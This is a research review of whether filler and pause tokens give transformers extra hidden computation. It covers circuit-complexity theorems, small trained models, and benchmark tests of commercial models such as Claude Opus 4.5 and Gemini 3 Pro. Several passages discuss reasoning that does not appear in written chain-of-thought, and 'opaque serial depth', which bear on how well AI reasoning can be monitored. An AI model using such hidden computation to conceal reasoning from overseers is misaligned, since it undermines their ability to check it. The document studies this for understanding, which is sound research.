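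Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapped traces on a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and describe the results as largely consistent with those from their small models. Before further training, the model found paths through 1.3% of the mazes without loops. After training on swapped traces, it found paths through 98.0%, but training on the paths alone gave 99.7%, so the swapped traces did not help. On the mazes with long corridors, the model scored 78.2% with no trace, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. On the caves, however, it did better with no trace than with either correct or swapped traces.

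*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that researchers should treat reasoning tokens as carriers of information between steps of the computation, not as English text. But changing the text's meaning often changes the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the correct answer in Qwen3 models' reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the models got wrong 40% to 58% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, even though they still had all the evidence. Paraphrasing the reasoning changed few answers, so the models were responding mainly to its meaning, not its exact wording.

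## Why can meaningless tokens give a transformer more computation?

The maze models trained on swapped traces may have benefited simply from having more tokens to compute over. A transformer runs even a meaningless token through all its layers, and later positions can use the results.

### More computation, but no longer a chain

If a model has L layers and n dots stand between the question and the answer, the dots add n × L layer computations. In an 80-layer model, 30 dots add 2,400 layer computations, compared with 80 at the position that produces the answer.

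Adding filler tokens doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. Attention passes information only from a lower layer to a higher one, so every path from the question to the answer crosses at most L layers, however many filler tokens it includes.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can use L layers to work out one token and another L layers to build on it. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) compare this with the blank "pause" tokens they trained models to use.

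| Between question and answer | Extra layer computations | Longest chain | With L = 80 and n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | L | 80 |
| n filler tokens | n × L | L | 80 |
| n written tokens | n × L | (n + 1) × L | 2,480 |

If the number of dots is fixed, the chain is the same whether the software supplies them or the model writes them.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. In a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026), so a row of dots does not increase it.

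### Why filler has to follow the question

If the same 30 dots come before every question, the model can't attend to the question from the dots, so their activations are identical each time. The dots might still influence the model, as any fixed opening text can, but the computation at those positions can't depend on the question.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found no benefit from filler before the question on tasks where filler after it helped. Goyal and colleagues also report that pause tokens mostly worked better after the prompt than before it. Their test is less direct because their fine-tuned models let every position in the prompt attend to every other, so pause tokens at the front could attend to the question.

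The same restriction affects the question's own tokens. The first word of a long question goes through all the layers without access to the last word. If the last word determines what to do with everything before it, the earlier positions can't use it, but dots after the question can.

### What extra positions can replace

Extra positions are most useful when a task splits into parts that don't depend on one another, but they can also shorten some tasks that look sequential. Suppose a prompt lists 40 lockers, each containing the key to another, and asks where someone who starts at locker 12 ends up after using 16 keys. A model could write down one locker after another. With enough dots, it could instead look up where all 40 keys lead at once, then combine these results to find where two keys lead from every locker, then four, eight and 16. This takes one round of lookups and four rounds of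 combining instead of 16 lookups in a row, but the model has to do the same work for the other 39 lockers.

Each round needs at least one more layer, and doubling the number of keys adds a round. A model that uses this method with a fixed number of layers will fail once the chain of keys is long enough, and adding more dots won't help.

To find out whether a cleverer method could avoid this, researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns a string of N bits into a yes or no. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a depth that stays fixed as N grows and a size that grows no faster than some power of N, such as N² or N³. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which check whether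 at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

Threshold gates can solve some problems that seem to need a long chain of steps. One example is parity, the problem of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A layer of threshold gates can test in parallel whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on, instead of going through it bit by bit. For 1011, the first three gates output 1 and the fourth outputs 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. This takes two layers of gates for a string of any length, whereas AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity.

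### What filler adds in theory

Earlier work had shown that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the transformer computes with numbers of about log N bits. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding filler doesn't change this. If the number of dots grows at most polynomially with N, so does the size of the circuit, and its depth stays fixed.

So filler can't take such a transformer beyond TC⁰. Researchers generally believe, but haven't proved, that some problems lie outside TC⁰, including graph connectivity, which asks whether a route links two points in a network. If they're right, written reasoning can take a transformer beyond TC⁰ when it is long enough.

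Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if they have enough filler tokens. Their proof turns each problem into a logical statement about positions in the input. For example, "some pair of numbers in this list adds up to ten" has two variables, one for each number's position. For an input with N positions, a statement with k variables needs about Nᵏ filler tokens, one for every way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer evaluates another part of the statement for all these assignments at once.

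London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use a more direct construction. They assign a pause token to every gate and every wire of a circuit, and use two transformer layers to simulate each layer of gates. The tokens are identical, but each position has its own encoding, a vector that marks its place in the sequence and determines which gate or wire the token represents.

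The theorems describe simplified transformers:

| Theorem | Attention | Bits per number | Vector size | Solvable with filler | Proved to exceed no filler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Averages the positions with the highest score | About log N | Fixed | Exactly TC⁰ | No |
| London and Kanade, low precision | Standard | Fixed | About log N | Exactly AC⁰ | Yes, with a condition |
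| London and Kanade, higher precision | Standard | About log N | About log N | Exactly TC⁰ | No |

All three results assume a fixed number of layers and let the amount of filler grow as any power of N. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that the model uses the same weights for every input length, has no position encodings, and can select which parts of the residual stream each layer reads before normalising them. London and Kanade assume arithmetic that rounds after every addition and caps values that are too large.

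London and Kanade's proof of a gain from pause tokens assumes that the weights may differ freely from one input length to the next. The proof relies on circuit size: a circuit whose size is some fixed power of N can simulate a transformer without pause tokens, and AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits. If one simple procedure has to generate the weights for all lengths, they can prove a gain only for a fixed depth and a number of pause tokens that grows faster than any power of N.

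At higher precision, the same argument would need a proof that some TC⁰ problems require large circuits, and mathematicians know far less about the limits of threshold circuits. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still described strong lower bounds for TC⁰ as a central open problem. London and Kanade therefore did not prove that filler adds anything in this case, although it very likely does.

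Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved that, with enough filler, the type of attention and the size of the vectors don't affect what an idealised transformer can compute, as long as each position has enough bits to identify its place. The number of layers and the precision of the numbers do matter. Merrill and Sabharwal also consider transformers that repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. With filler, about log N repetitions are enough for graph connectivity, much as the locker problem needs one more round each time the number of keys doubles. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), padding provides more workspace and repetition provides more sequential depth.

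These theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit. They don't rule out a transformer answering any particular question of ordinary length, because a large enough network could store the answers to all questions up to that length. In principle, 80 layers of doubling could follow more keys than any prompt could list. The theorems also don't show that training would find such a method.

### A task that suits filler

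Pfau and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn to use filler on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit strings, and the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every column of digits. In symbols, there must be three different positions i, j and k such that xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10) in every column.

Take the list A = 36, B = 47, C = 28, D = 56. The answer is yes, because A, C and D give 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 in the first column and 6 + 8 + 6 = 20 in the second. Six dots, one for each pair, are enough to find this out:

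| Dot | Pair | Sum | String needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 73 | 37 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 54 | 56 | Yes, D |
| 3 | A + D | 82 | 28 | Yes, C |
| 4 | B + C | 65 | 45 | No |
| 5 | B + D | 93 | 17 | No |
| 6 | C + D | 74 | 36 | Yes, A |

In one layer, each dot attends to its pair and adds the two strings. In the next, it searches the list for a third string that completes the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. No dot depends on another's result, so a list ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many dots but no more layers.

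The researchers trained a small Llama model with 34 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads from scratch on 10 million problems. In the filler condition, half the training sequences had dots between the problem and the answer, and the other half had a CoT that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. The researchers trained a separate model to answer immediately, with 25 passes through its training data instead of five.

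With six strings of three digits, the model could learn the task with or without dots. The gap in accuracy widened as the lists grew, and with 12 strings the model scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. Longer strings had a similar effect. With lists of eight strings, a gap appeared once the strings had six digits, while with lists of ten it appeared with only three digits.

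Without dots, this four-layer transformer didn't learn to solve these problems in one step, even with more training, but that doesn't prove that a four-layer transformer can't. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 items, though they consider the estimate far too generous to be realistic.

Their second task, 2SUM-Transform, tests what happens when crucial information comes last. The model has to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero, but the researchers shifted all the digits according to one of ten patterns, and the input gives the pattern only at the end. The layers can't undo the shift at the positions where the numbers appear, because the pattern isn't available there.

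| Task | Immediate answer | Filler | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 strings of three digits | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform, best of five runs | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Always giving the most common answer to 2SUM-Transform would score 63%. The filler in this task repeated the shifted numbers, with a dot after each. This adds no information, but it puts the numbers after the name of the pattern, so the network can undo the shift there. The result is therefore stronger evidence that later positions help than that tokens without content help.

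### What the dots contained

A model could in principle do better with dots without using them for computation. To check, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on 3SUM lists of 14 strings with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. Fourteen strings form 91 pairs, about half the number of dots, so an efficient method would be nearly finished at the 60% point.

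To check whether the retrained layer was solving the problem itself, the researchers repeated the test with lists of ten single digits, which the model can solve without dots. Accuracy there reached 100% with only 2% of the dots, so the steady rise in the harder task reflects computation in the earlier layers. The test doesn't show that each dot held the sum of one pair, because the retrained layer only had to give the final yes or no.

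### Why filler is hard to learn

The model learned to use the dots only because half its training data spelled out the pair sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately.

The kind of reasoning in the training data also affected whether dots helped. In another experiment, the model trained on written reasoning that adapted to each problem, checking the next column only after finding three strings that added up to zero in the first. In eight of nine runs, dots didn't help the model. The ninth model scored over 95% on lists of ten, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so most of them added little.

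The difference makes sense because a list of pair sums in a fixed order gives each position a target that the layers can compute directly from the question. Training on that list teaches the layers a computation they can still do when the token is a dot. In adaptive reasoning, each step depends on results already written in the text, and a dot doesn't carry those results forward. Most reasoning that people write is adaptive, so Pfau and colleagues suspected that ordinary text might not teach models to use filler. But Brauer and colleagues later found that filler helped some much larger models without special training.

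London and Kanade had the same difficulty with parity. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits, and none beat chance when trained on final answers alone. They then added training targets at intermediate positions. For models with pause tokens, the targets were the threshold answers from the parity circuit: at least one 1, at least two, and so on. A model with one-way attention and no pause tokens, trained on the running parity at each bit, dropped to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position attend to the whole string kept accuracy almost perfect until about 200 bits, and pause tokens did better still. Part of the benefit of pause tokens thus seems to come from access to the whole input. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the models with one-way attention and no pause tokens learned from a different kind of target.

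### Pause tokens in language models

Goyal and colleagues showed that models can also learn to use blank tokens by training on ordinary text. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. They inserted pause tokens at random places, making up about a tenth of each sequence, and did not train the models to predict them. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses after each prompt, and reported the better result.

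The larger model beat a normally trained one on eight of the nine tasks. The gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage, and up to 8 on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. This pattern fits the idea that pauses add breadth and not depth, since a model can search a passage in parallel but has to solve a word problem in steps. But the models were so weak at word problems that the small gain is little evidence either way.

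When the researchers pretrained with pauses but left them out afterwards, performance clearly improved on only two tasks, so most of the gains came from the pauses before the answer rather than from generally better training. When they introduced pauses only during fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, mostly by less, and GSM8K got worse. They suggest that normal pretraining makes a model too used to answering quickly. More pauses weren't always better. On GSM8K, 10 pauses worked best, and the gain had disappeared at 50.

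Later methods avoid the special pretraining but have other requirements. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes one, DART, that needs an extra module and several additional training objectives to make filler useful.

### Turning written steps into blanks

Another way to train a model to do this computation is to start with written reasoning and gradually blank it out. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with a harder version of parity in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. The model saw 30 bits and had to give the parity of 16 of them, without being told which ones. The written reasoning combined the 16 bits in pairs to get eight results, then combined those to get four, two and finally one. This produced 15 written values but required only four steps that had to happen in order.

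Training had four stages. The first showed all the intermediate values, and each later stage replaced one more level with zeros, starting from the bottom. By the end, the four-layer model received only the input bits and these zeros, and it reached 100% accuracy in a single forward pass. Its attention patterns showed that each layer handled one level, and each position in that level attended almost entirely to the two values it had to combine.

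Huang and colleagues also proved that this training works for larger problems, where the number of secret bits k grows in proportion to the total number of bits. A transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the input length, which comparable training on answers alone can't do. The proof uses a heavily simplified transformer. Its attention depends only on position, a fixed function combines each pair of bits, and the researchers assigned each level of the calculation to a layer in advance. The network therefore had to learn which values to combine, but not how to split the problem into levels.

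Blanks aren't always necessary for this kind of learning. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to simulate simple machines that change state with every input symbol, for up to 25 steps. The transformers couldn't learn this from final answers alone, but they learned it easily with written steps, and often stayed perfectly accurate on new inputs of the same kind after the researchers gradually removed those steps. Some succeeded with a single layer, and larger vectors helped more than extra layers did. These results are consistent with the limits on depth, which concern inputs of any length. A wide, shallow network can learn a shortcut that works for 25 steps but would fail for much longer inputs.

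## Do language models benefit from filler tokens without being trained to?

The small networks in these experiments learned to use blank positions because researchers trained them to. General-purpose language models are trained mostly on ordinary text, where a long row of dots rarely appears between a question and its answer. For several years, tests suggested that these models gained almost nothing from filler. Since late 2025, researchers have found clear gains in some of the strongest models.

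### The early tests

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) first used dots as a control in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, to test whether the extra computation alone explains why written reasoning helps. They prompted models to write only dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as without the dots.

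Lanham and colleagues found no gain in 2023 either. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, they replaced the model's written reasoning with "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written for that question. Accuracy fell slightly on some sets, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. There was little room for improvement, though, because even real reasoning raised accuracy by more than five percentage points on only one of the eight sets.

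Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had models write something irrelevant before answering, such as the letters of the alphabet. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't improve on mathematics tasks, and the GPT-3 models didn't improve on thirteen tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4, however, scored about ten points higher on GSM8K, though it showed no clear gain on three other mathematics tasks. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues cited the results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 and concluded that commercial models did not benefit from filler on common benchmarks.

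### Counting to 300 before the answer

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, returned to the question with newer models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt used two sets of problems. The first had 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school pupils, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. In one problem, the model has to work out how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (the answer is 105). The second set had up to 3,000 computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations each, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number.

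The prompt started with ten solved examples, laid out as earlier exchanges in the conversation. Each message told the model to answer immediately with only a number, stated the problem, and then gave a line of filler: "Filler: 1 2 3" and so on up to a chosen number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply, which left the model little opportunity to write any reasoning first. (The number at the end of the count is not the number of tokens. Counting to 100 takes about 200.)

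These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Filler counts up to | Competition problems | Generated arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | Not tested |

Most of the gain came from the first 30 numbers, and very long counts were somewhat worse than moderate ones. The content of the filler mattered little. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum (mock Latin placeholder text).

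The gain of 5.8 points on 907 problems is unlikely to be due to chance. Greenblatt used a paired test, which looks at the difference on each problem, because the model answered the same problems in both conditions and mostly got the same ones right. The p-value was about 4 in 10 million. If the two conditions had used unrelated sets of problems, chance would produce a difference that large about once in 80 attempts. If the model answered each problem once, the paired result implies that filler turned roughly 80 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones.

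### Which models gained

Greenblatt tested 17 models with filler, and also tried stating the problem several times instead. The competition set used either counting to 300 or five statements of the problem, and arithmetic used either counting to 100 or ten statements. These lengths came from trials mostly on Anthropic's models. The table shows eleven of the 17 models.

| Model | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeated | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeated |
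|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 38.0% | 39.4% | 36.8% | 42.5% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
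| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

Only Anthropic's and Google's larger models gained clearly from filler. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 gained about two points on the competition problems, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.031, but with so many comparisons, a few p-values this low will occur by chance. Brauer and colleagues later found gains in DeepSeek V3 on other tasks. GPT-4 gained nothing on either set, so the improvement Sachan saw on GSM8K doesn't seem to extend to other mathematics.

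Gemini 3 Pro's drop on arithmetic, from 53.2% to 31.8%, is far too large to be chance. But the model improved on arithmetic when the prompt stated the problem ten times, and it improved on the competition problems with filler. The scoring may explain the drop. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so in later tests Greenblatt tried to suppress it with the prompt and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Some lengths of filler made Gemini models reason much more often. If that happened here, the score fell because more responses were marked wrong for containing reasoning, not because the model got worse at arithmetic.

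Gains from repeating the problem appear in earlier models than gains from filler do. Stating a competition problem five times raised accuracy from 19.2% to 21.9% for Claude 3 Opus and from 20.9% to 26.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. The evidence is weak for Opus (p = 0.016) but strong for Sonnet. Greenblatt suspects that models start to benefit from repetition at a fairly sharp threshold of ability. Accuracy without repetition doesn't show where that threshold is, since GPT-5.1 also started at 20.9% but didn't improve.

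### Does the prompt act as a cue?

The prompt told the model that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem". Perhaps those words alone led it to produce more accurate answers. After a reader raised this possibility, Greenblatt varied the wording for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| What the prompt said about filler | Was there any filler? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
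| Nothing | No | 45.2% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | Yes | 51.1% |
| It is a distraction | Yes | 51.1% |
| Nothing | Yes | 50.4% |

Telling the model that the prompt would include filler tokens had almost no effect when the tokens were left out. Including them helped no matter what the prompt called them, so the benefit must come from the tokens themselves, at least in this model.

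The filler tokens could still be a cue, since a long row of numbers makes any prompt look unusual. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers, with the word "pause" repeated either before or after the question. It scored 71.8% without the pauses, 73.4% with them before the question and 80.7% with them after it. On arithmetic like Greenblatt's, the three scores were 45.8%, 44.2% and 52.5%. A row of pauses looks equally odd in either place, but the model can only process the question at positions that come after it. The results therefore favour the explanation that the model does some useful computation on the question at those positions.

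The same explanation doesn't fit every gain. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples. Adding counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. With attention blocked, the filler positions couldn't have computed anything about the numbers in the question. They may have helped by changing how later positions distribute their attention, or by moving the answer further from the question. To establish latent computation, a researcher therefore also has to show that the gain depends on the filler's access to the question.

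### Repeating the problem

Repeating the problem differs from adding filler because the repeated words are relevant to the task, though they add no new information. In Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, repetition helped about as much as counting did, and in weaker models it often helped more. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from repetition and 1.2 from filler.

Each position in a second copy of the problem starts with a relevant number or word in its residual stream, whereas at a dot the network has to get everything it needs through attention. This advantage might be why weaker models do better with repeats, but Greenblatt's results don't test that explanation.

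Opus 4.5 got most of the benefit from one extra copy of the problem. Its accuracy on the full set of arithmetic problems rose from 46.2% with one copy to 55.1% with two, and levelled off at about 60% with five or more.

### Memorised answers and arithmetic

Competition problems are widely available online, so a model may have memorised some of the answers. Greenblatt rejected several well-known collections for this reason. Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of their problems without reasoning, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. On the 907 problems in the final set, accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose. Greenblatt thinks most of these problems were probably in the training data, but usually not next to their answers.

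Contamination would also have to affect the two conditions differently to explain the gain, since both used the same problems. That is conceivable if filler helps a model recall answers, but the gain was twice as large on the arithmetic problems, which were newly generated.

It is harder to tell what kind of work the filler helped with, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the results are consistent with it helping only with arithmetic. Many of the competition problems need only basic algebra followed by some calculation, and a model that must answer immediately may fail at the calculation even when a person would find the algebra harder.

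Greenblatt also described the results as a case of "(very basic) meta-cognition", and several readers objected. One suggested that the model was just doing more operations in parallel, and another that it might be trying different strategies at different positions, which would help in the same way as taking the best of several attempts. Greenblatt replied that the word meant "somewhat flexibly deciding what to think about" and conceded that the claim needed more caveats. But a network that applied one fixed procedure at every filler position could produce the same accuracy scores, so the scores are no evidence of flexible control.

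### Questions that chain facts together

A two-hop question requires two lookups, the second of which uses the answer to the first. For example, "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Because such questions involve no calculation, they can show whether filler tokens help with anything besides arithmetic.

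Earlier work had found that models were poor at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, so the models couldn't have memorised the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Greenblatt (2026) built the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* by joining real facts in unlikely ways, so that training data would seldom contain the combination. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be correct less than 5% of the time. Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions when allowed to reason in writing.

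Counting to 300 had a large effect on immediate answers:

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

To answer a typical three-hop question, a model must recall the atomic number of iodine, add it to 1900, recall who won the Nobel Prize in Physics that year, and recall the day of the month on which the winner was born. Only one of these steps is arithmetic, and it is easy, so filler seems to help with more than arithmetic. On four-hop questions, every model did about as badly as guessing.

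The Gemini figures may be too high, because the service that ran the model might sometimes have hidden its reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance that they greatly overstate the model's ability to answer without written reasoning at a bit under 10%. Two checks make this less likely. Greenblatt limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the model still failed on the four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning would have helped most. Scores also depend on the choice of facts. With better-known facts, Opus 4 with filler answered 52% of two-hop questions correctly, up from 31%, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 60% to 53%.

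In 2023 another researcher, Leo Gao, predicted that models would still struggle with questions like these by 2026. The harder of his two test questions was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never got it right in 128 attempts each. This is a single question, and it is unusually easy for its type. On a set of similar questions, Gemini scored 36% with filler.

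Extra positions don't add any layers, so it is puzzling that they help with lookups that have to happen in order. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog suggested two hypotheses for why repeating the problem helps. Repetition might make the task more prominent in the model's activations. Or the model might make many unreliable attempts at the whole chain of lookups in parallel and combine them, so that the combined answer is right even though each attempt usually fails. The second hypothesis would also apply to filler tokens.

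Repeating the question may also help in some of the same ways as solved examples. Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when Greenblatt asked it to add two numbers it had to recall, such as an atomic number and an age at death, without giving it any examples. Stating the question five times raised the score to 84.7%, close to the 85.7% it reached when the prompt also included ten examples. Examples mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, so part of the benefit of repetition here may have little to do with extra computation. Greenblatt couldn't explain the result.

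### Small models with public weights

The results so far suggest that filler helps only models that are already quite capable, but Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*. They inserted spaces, line breaks, dots and other characters just before "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions, without giving any solved examples. The largest gain, 12.4 points, was in the smallest model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2.

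Their results with spaces show how uneven the effect was. The "best" column gives the highest score at any length from 16 spaces up:

| Model | MMLU, no filler | Best | ARC Challenge, no filler | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6% | 44.5% | 42.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.8% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.5% | 78.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% | 78.7% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
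| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 82.7% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

Jang and colleagues argue that extra positions make up for a small model's lack of parameters. But Gemma, the second-smallest model, did worse on MMLU with every length of filler, while the larger Llama improved. Picking the best result from many filler lengths and characters also tends to exaggerate gains.

SmolLM2 may have improved simply because the row of spaces weakened a bias towards one answer letter, not because the model used the spaces for computation. The researchers took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, and a weak model given no examples may favour one letter whatever the question is. Testing filler before the question would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but they didn't do this. The gains they found on mathematics problems don't distinguish between them either, because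 the prompts in those tests included written solution steps.

Very long filler sharply reduced Llama's accuracy. Its MMLU score was 64.4% with 1,024 spaces and 32.5% with 2,048, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Opus 4.5 lost only about a point when the filler count rose from 1,000 to 3,000.

### Newer models in 2026

Baherwani and colleagues tested thirteen models in 2026, including several that came out after Greenblatt's first study. They showed each model ten solved examples, used counting to 100 as the filler, and gave it 1,000 arithmetic expressions and 1,000 four-digit multiplications to solve.

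| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
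| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Opus 4.5's gain on arithmetic is close to the 11.9 points Greenblatt found. The smallest changes in the table may be noise. Baherwani and colleagues report margins of error of about 1.5 points for most scores. They call these 95% intervals, but the margins are the size of a single standard error for 1,000 problems.

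The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is misleading because the researchers discarded about 90% of the responses in the filler condition, and the rest probably came from easier problems. The software for Opus 4.6 doesn't let users write the start of the reply, and the discarded responses were those in which the model reasoned in writing despite its instructions. Discarding responses this way can raise the score considerably. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% when it wrote the filler itself and the researchers discarded the responses with reasoning, but 57.0% when they prevented it from reasoning. The 7.1-point gain on multiplication looks more reliable, since its margin of error is what one would expect if they had kept nearly all the responses.

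GPT-5.5 solved almost everything without filler, so these problems are now too easy to show whether it benefits.

Several models with public weights did better at multiplication with filler tokens, but not at nested arithmetic. This is consistent with filler helping with steps that can be done in parallel. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen independent single-digit products, whereas most operations in a nested expression depend on an earlier result. The models were also much worse at the arithmetic without filler, and filler may not help with problems that are far too hard for the model.

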